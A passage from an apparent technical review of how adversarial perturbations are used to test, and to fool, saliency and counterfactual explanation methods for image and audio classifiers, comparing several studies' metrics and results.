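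| RCSB | 3.04 | 98.9% | 0.94 | 3.22 |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 99.4% | 0.94 | 2.67 |
| Luu and colleagues | 7.56 | not given | 0.90 | 5.08 |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% | 0.94 | 2.28 |

CLEAR has the best FID, changes almost every label and runs 58 times as fast as DiME. But Augustin and colleagues note that FID favours methods that change little, because an untouched photograph is perfectly realistic. For smiling, CLEAR starts from the 5% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest, keeps the largest connected region and widens it slightly. Everything outside the final mask is copied exactly from the original, so some of the improvement in FID since DiME must come from copying more of the picture.

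The masks also limit what an explanation can reveal. If the classifier relies on both the mouth and the hair but Grad-CAM's largest region covers only the mouth, the hair can't change, and the viewer will conclude that the hair doesn't matter. DiME, which has no mask, has the best Correlation Difference in the table, which is consistent with this concern.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. He and Gori argue that explanations based on a classifier inherit its biases, including its reliance on shortcuts. Their method learns which features distinguish two sets of medical images, such as images of patients and of healthy people, and swaps only those features. This may be a good way to study a disease, but it can't explain a particular classifier's decision. The method would give the same explanation for two classifiers that relied on completely different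 features, even if one had learned a shortcut that doctors needed to know about.

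## Using perturbations to test explanation methods

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels decided the label. Adversarial perturbations can avoid this problem. If a researcher changes only one part of an image and the classifier's label changes, that part contains the cause of the new label, and a good explanation method should find it.

### Planting the cause of an error

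Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, built a test on this idea. They used 112 of their own photographs, so that none could have been in the training data of the classifier, Inception v3. A program divided each photograph into regions of similar colour. The team then attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time, changing only the pixels inside the region and trying to make the network classify the photograph as "wolf spider". In one case, faint noise on a single blossom made the network classify a flower as a wolf spider. Of at most 1,120 attempts, 608 succeeded.

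The study tested three explanation methods. Gradient saliency ranks pixels by how much a small change in each affects the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation also follows the gradient, but drops negative signals as it moves back through the network. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, varies the patches, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses.

For each altered photograph, the team took LIME's top patch, its top two patches and so on up to 20, and gave the other methods the same number of pixels. This produced 12,160 explanations per method. They compared the marked pixels $P$ with the attacked region $C$ using the Jaccard index,

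$$J(P,C) = \frac{|P \cap C|}{|P \cup C|},$$

and a second score, the share of all pixels on which $P$ and $C$ agree. The table gives average ranks from 1 (best) to 3.

| Method | Jaccard index | Share of pixels that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |

Göpfert and colleagues conclude that all three methods find a substantial part of the attacked region and that LIME does best. The ranks don't show how much better it is, since a method that narrowly loses every comparison ranks the same as one that loses badly. The second score is also lenient, since an explanation that marks nothing scores 0.95 if the attacked region covers 5% of the picture.

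LIME may have had an advantage too, because it marks whole patches of similar pixels and the attacked regions were also patches of similar colour. The two sets of patches had different boundaries, so LIME was unlikely to get a perfect score. But the gradient methods mark scattered pixels, which can lower their scores even when those pixels are the ones that affect the label. A map that marked half the pixels in the region and nothing else would have a Jaccard index of 0.5, even if the other half had no effect on the label.

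A low score therefore doesn't prove that a map is wrong. Göpfert and colleagues add that pixels outside the attacked region still contribute to the prediction. Suppose a photograph scores 6 for "flower" and 4 for "wolf spider" because thin stems in the background look like legs. An attack on one blossom adds 3 to the spider score, raising it to 7 and changing the label. The stems still contribute more to the spider score than the blossom does, so a map that highlights them correctly explains the score, though only the blossom explains why the label changed. A map that misses the blossom entirely is harder to defend.

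LIME did much worse in a follow-up on sound. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, attacked a network that detects singing. They divided each spectrogram, a picture of sound by time and frequency, into 20 segments. LIME easily found shapes the team had drawn on the spectrogram by hand, but it had more trouble with faint adversarial perturbations. When the team kept only the parts of a perturbation in LIME's top three segments, the label changed in 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the setting. Choosing the segments with the largest changes nearly always worked better.

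They then selected excerpts where altering a single segment was enough to change the label. LIME identified that segment less than half the time, although guessing would have found it only 5% of the time. This may be because LIME replaces a whole segment with an average value, which removes the music as well as the planted change, so its ranking mixes the effects of both. LIME's score for how well its linear model fits was only slightly higher when LIME identified the right segment.

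An attacker can also design a change that the explanation map doesn't highlight. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, pasted a visible patch into the corner of 50,000 ImageNet photographs to produce a randomly chosen label. The patch covered 8.2% of the picture, and Grad-CAM's map for the new label had 76.3% of its total brightness there. When they also penalised brightness inside the patch, that share fell to 6.8%, below the 8.2% that a uniform map would give. The penalty also reduced the share of photographs that received the chosen label from nearly 100% to 77.9%.

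Grad-CAM's map gave almost no weight to the patch, the only part of the picture that had changed. That is stronger evidence against Grad-CAM than a low average score would be. It shows that Grad-CAM can miss the cause of a prediction, but because this patch was designed to make it do so, the result doesn't show that Grad-CAM often fails in other cases.

### When the map and the perturbation check each other

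Without a planted cause, agreement between a perturbation and a saliency map doesn't show that either is correct. Pochimireddy and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ maps to judge whether their perturbations fell in the right places. *CAMERAS* (2021), which proposes a saliency method, instead uses adversarial perturbations to judge the map, on the grounds that both look for the pixels that most affect the prediction. If each serves as the standard for the other, neither has been checked independently. Both also depend on the same network's gradients, so they can easily share errors.

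For example, a classifier might recognise a plain white mug on a patterned cloth by its handle, which fills two of the 100 squares in a grid over the photograph. An attack with an SSIM constraint puts most of its changes in the 20 squares with the most contrast, all on the cloth. A saliency method that responds to edges marks 20 squares, including 18 of the same ones. Neither method found the handle. They share far more squares than the average of four for two random choices of 20 because both followed texture.

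*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that looks for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. The paper includes a control that would help here. It checks for edge-tracing as Elliott and colleagues did, by randomising the network's weights, but measures the result over 100 photographs. The maps from before and after randomisation had a correlation of 0.28, and their marked regions had a Jaccard index of only 0.04.

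They also avoided what they call a "circular measurement", in which the same network produces the map and scores it. The maps in this table came from a vision transformer. To score each map, they kept the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest from their neighbours, and measured how much probability a different network still gave the original class. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

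| Pixels kept | Scored on the same network | Scored on a different network |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Random, scattered | 51.6% | 43.9% |

SEAMS keeps most of its score on the second network, but randomly scattered pixels score almost as well and easily beat integrated gradients. The gaps between scattered pixels are easy to fill in, so the test partly measures how easily the image can be reconstructed. A second network also can't fully replace the first, because if the first relied on an unusual shortcut, an accurate map of that shortcut might score badly on the second.

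### How small a change the named pixels need

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, use perturbations to score an explanation without planting anything. They wanted to avoid tests that remove pixels, because removal requires a replacement value and favours pixels far from it. If the replacement is black, for instance, removing a black dog changes nothing. They instead ask how small a perturbation can change the label when it may alter only a set of pixels $S$:

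$$\epsilon_S = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \quad \delta_k = 0 \text{ for } k \notin S.$$

If an explanation correctly identifies the important pixels, a small perturbation to those pixels alone should be enough to change the network's prediction, while a perturbation restricted to the other pixels should have to be large. Computing the exact minimum perturbation is infeasible for a large network, so the team estimated it with projected gradient descent. The estimate is an upper limit, so a weak attack would overestimate the minimum and make the pixels look less important than they are.

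Each method selected between 5% and 45% of the pixels, and the area under the resulting curve was averaged over 100 pictures. The counterfactual method in the table is the one by Wachter and colleagues, with a limit on the number of changed pixels. SHAP divides the prediction among the pixels according to their average contribution.

| Method | Digits, named pixels (lower is better) | Digits, other pixels (higher is better) | ImageNet, named pixels | ImageNet, other pixels |
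|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.0 | 86.0 | 46.3 | 26.0 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Counterfactual | 102.8 | 69.9 | 46.1 | 27.1 |
| Random order | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |

Greedy-AS, the team's own method, builds up the set of named pixels in steps. At each step, it adds the pixels that improve the score most on average when combined with random groups of other pixels. It has the best score in every column of the table, but Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that it optimises those scores. For named pixels on ImageNet, its lead over the gradient and counterfactual methods was small enough to be due to chance.

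They were more surprised that the plain gradient did so well, and suggest that this is because it needs no replacement value. The test itself may also favour it. If the margin is $M$ and the classifier is roughly linear near the picture, with gradient $g$, the smallest perturbation within $S$ has length

$$\epsilon_S = \frac{M}{\|g_S\|_2},$$

where $g_S$ is the part of the gradient inside $S$. The best set of any given size therefore contains the pixels with the largest gradients, which are exactly the ones gradient saliency names. Greedy-AS can beat it only because real networks bend.

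Trędowicz and colleagues ran a similar test and drew the opposite conclusion from it. They attacked only the top 5% of pixels named by each method, and count it in SEAMS's favour that its pixels were hard to exploit. On one vision transformer, changes of up to 8 grey levels succeeded 85.2% of the time with SEAMS's pixels and 98.8% with those from integrated gradients. By Hsieh and colleagues' standard, this makes SEAMS the worse explanation. (The arrows in the SEAMS paper's table also mark easier attacks as better, which contradicts its caption.)

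The disagreement is about whether an explanation should mark every pixel that affects the score or only enough pixels to keep the label. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, changing any berry may affect the score, but one berry may be enough to keep the label. SEAMS searches for that one berry, while a gradient method marks them all. Hsieh and colleagues' other score, which holds the selected pixels fixed and attacks the rest, is a better test of whether the selected pixels are enough.

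Researchers also disagree about whether such tests use realistic pictures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a proposal by Nieradzik and colleagues to replace pixel removal with adversarial perturbations because the resulting pictures are more realistic. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that nobody can guarantee that perturbed pictures resemble the model's training data, and changes the model or its data instead. A faint perturbation looks more natural to people than a grey patch of removed pixels, but the network may not process it like a natural picture.

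### Replacing L2 with a perceptual measure

Hsieh and colleagues used only L2 in their experiments. With the local SSIM penalty instead, the smallest possible cost in the linear case becomes

$$\frac{M^2}{\sum_{k \in S} g_k^2\,(2\sigma_k^2 + C_2)}.$$

An explanation now scores well if it selects pixels that have large gradients or lie in busy texture. In the earlier photograph of an egg in straw, the egg had a local variance of 25 and the straw 2500. Suppose the margin must fall by 6, and changing a pixel by one grey level lowers it by 0.03 in the egg and 0.01 in the straw. One explanation selects 100 egg pixels and another selects 100 straw pixels.

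| Named pixels | Change needed in each | L2 length | Loss of local SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 2 levels | 20 | 0.037 |
| Straw | 6 levels | 60 | 0.007 |

The explanation that highlights the egg scores better with L2, and the one that highlights the straw scores better with SSIM, even though the classifier is the same in both cases and is three times as sensitive to the egg. With SSIM, the test measures where someone could change the label without harming the picture's appearance. This is useful to know, but it is a poor way to judge an explanation of the classifier.

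A penalty on the classifier's own features could be more suitable. In the earlier two-pixel example, the early layers amplified the first pixel tenfold, while the later layers relied mainly on the second. Lowering the margin by 1 requires changing either the first pixel by 0.5 or the second by 1, so L2 favours the first pixel as the explanation. The combined feature and pixel penalty is about 25 for the first change and 2 for the second, so it favours the second pixel. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the explanation should cover the whole network or only what its later layers use.

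### Changing the map without changing the label

Some attacks change the explanation without changing the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains geometrically why this is possible in networks with ReLU layers. The prediction consists of linear pieces joined at their edges, so it changes gradually, but its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges.

Such a network can output the larger of two pixel values. If the pixels are 0.51 and 0.50, the output is 0.51 and the gradient depends entirely on the first pixel. Lowering that pixel by 0.02 changes the output to 0.50, and the gradient then depends entirely on the second. The map is correct in both cases, even though it has flipped. Subramanya and colleagues similarly argue that perturbing a real picture may strengthen other evidence for the same label, in which case the map should change. An unstable map can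 therefore still be correct, although the instability is a problem for anyone who relies on it.

An explanation method can score well on robustness but badly on stability. Hsieh and colleagues measured how many of a method's top 20% of pixels were replaced, in the worst case they found, after a small change to a handwritten digit. The figure was 61% for Greedy-AS, 45% for the plain gradient and 20% for a method that averages gradients over many starting pictures.

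*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) shows that an attacker can change an explanation without access to the network's gradients. The attack takes an image of the second most likely class, finds the values that an explanation method ranks highest in it, and blends them faintly into the original image. With a 3% blend of the top tenth of these values, explanations from a version of SHAP changed by 71.9% on a vision transformer, compared with 31.5% for random noise. Two equally strong explanation maps with no pixels in common would differ by 200%. The classifier's confidence moved by about one percentage point.

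On ResNet-18, the same attack changed the explanation by 37.6% and random noise changed it by 35.4%, so random noise alone can cause most of that instability. Pesce and colleagues used SSIM to check that the images still looked alike, and the noisy images scored slightly higher than the attacked ones.

Babadi and Karimipour (*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, 2026) attack CLIP, whose maps show how well each patch of a picture matches a piece of text. Their method, X-Shift, changes a limited number of pixels to move the map towards an unrelated concept, for example from a bench to the ground. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the average change in probability was at most about 0.004. The Jaccard index between the most highlighted patches before and after was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. If both maps highlight the same number of patches,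 about two thirds of them stayed the same on ImageNet and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k, so the maps usually moved less than the paper's pictures suggest.

CLIP's label comes from a summary of the whole image, while the explanation map comes from separate summaries of its patches. The attack changes the patch summaries while keeping the whole-image summary steady. Its success therefore casts doubt on whether these maps explain the label, even when nobody has tampered with them.

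Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, add a perceptual constraint to this kind of attack. They used 100 recordings and three networks that detect AI-generated songs, with maps from Grad-CAM and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Their attack makes the new map as different as possible from the old one, penalises any change of label, and adds the penalty

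$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 20\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}(\delta)| - T(x))^2\big].$$

$\mathcal{F}(\delta)$ is the strength of the added sound at each frequency, and $T(x)$ is the threshold below which the original recording should mask it. This threshold corresponds to the just-noticeable difference in an image. Sound below the threshold adds no penalty, and the penalty for louder sound grows with the square of the excess in decibels.

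They compared it with projected gradient descent, which limited only the size of the change, and with an audio version of X-Shift. They assessed the sound with six automatic measures. The table shows the median result for one of them, PEAQ, on which 0 means listeners should hear no difference, −2 that the difference is slightly annoying and −4 that it is very annoying.

| Network | Perceptual attack | Projected gradient descent | X-Shift |
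|---|---|---|---|
| AST | −2.00 | −3.39 | −1.80 |
| SpecTTTra | −2.55 | −3.39 | −2.10 |
| VGGish | −0.41 | −3.37 | −2.16 |

The perceptual attack sounds much better than projected gradient descent on all three networks, but X-Shift sounds even better on two of them. A median of −2 or below is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the perturbations as inaudible. Other measures were more favourable, but the study did not test whether human listeners could hear the perturbations.

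To compare the attacks, Kitłowski and colleagues multiply the change in the map by a sound-quality score between 0 and 1, and count any recording whose label changed as zero. The perceptual attack had the best average rank, 4.17, compared with 5.00 for projected gradient descent and 5.83 for X-Shift. It may not have changed the maps most, because better sound quality can make up for a smaller change. For example, a change of 0.4 with a quality of 0.9 scores 0.36, while a change of 0.6 with a quality of 0.5 scores 0.30.

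Dense recordings, such as rock and electronic music, were the easiest to attack, and classical and acoustic pieces with frequent silences were the hardest. Dense music can mask more added sound, much as busy texture hides changes in a picture. An explanation's apparent stability under a perceptual constraint therefore depends partly on how much added sound the recording can mask.
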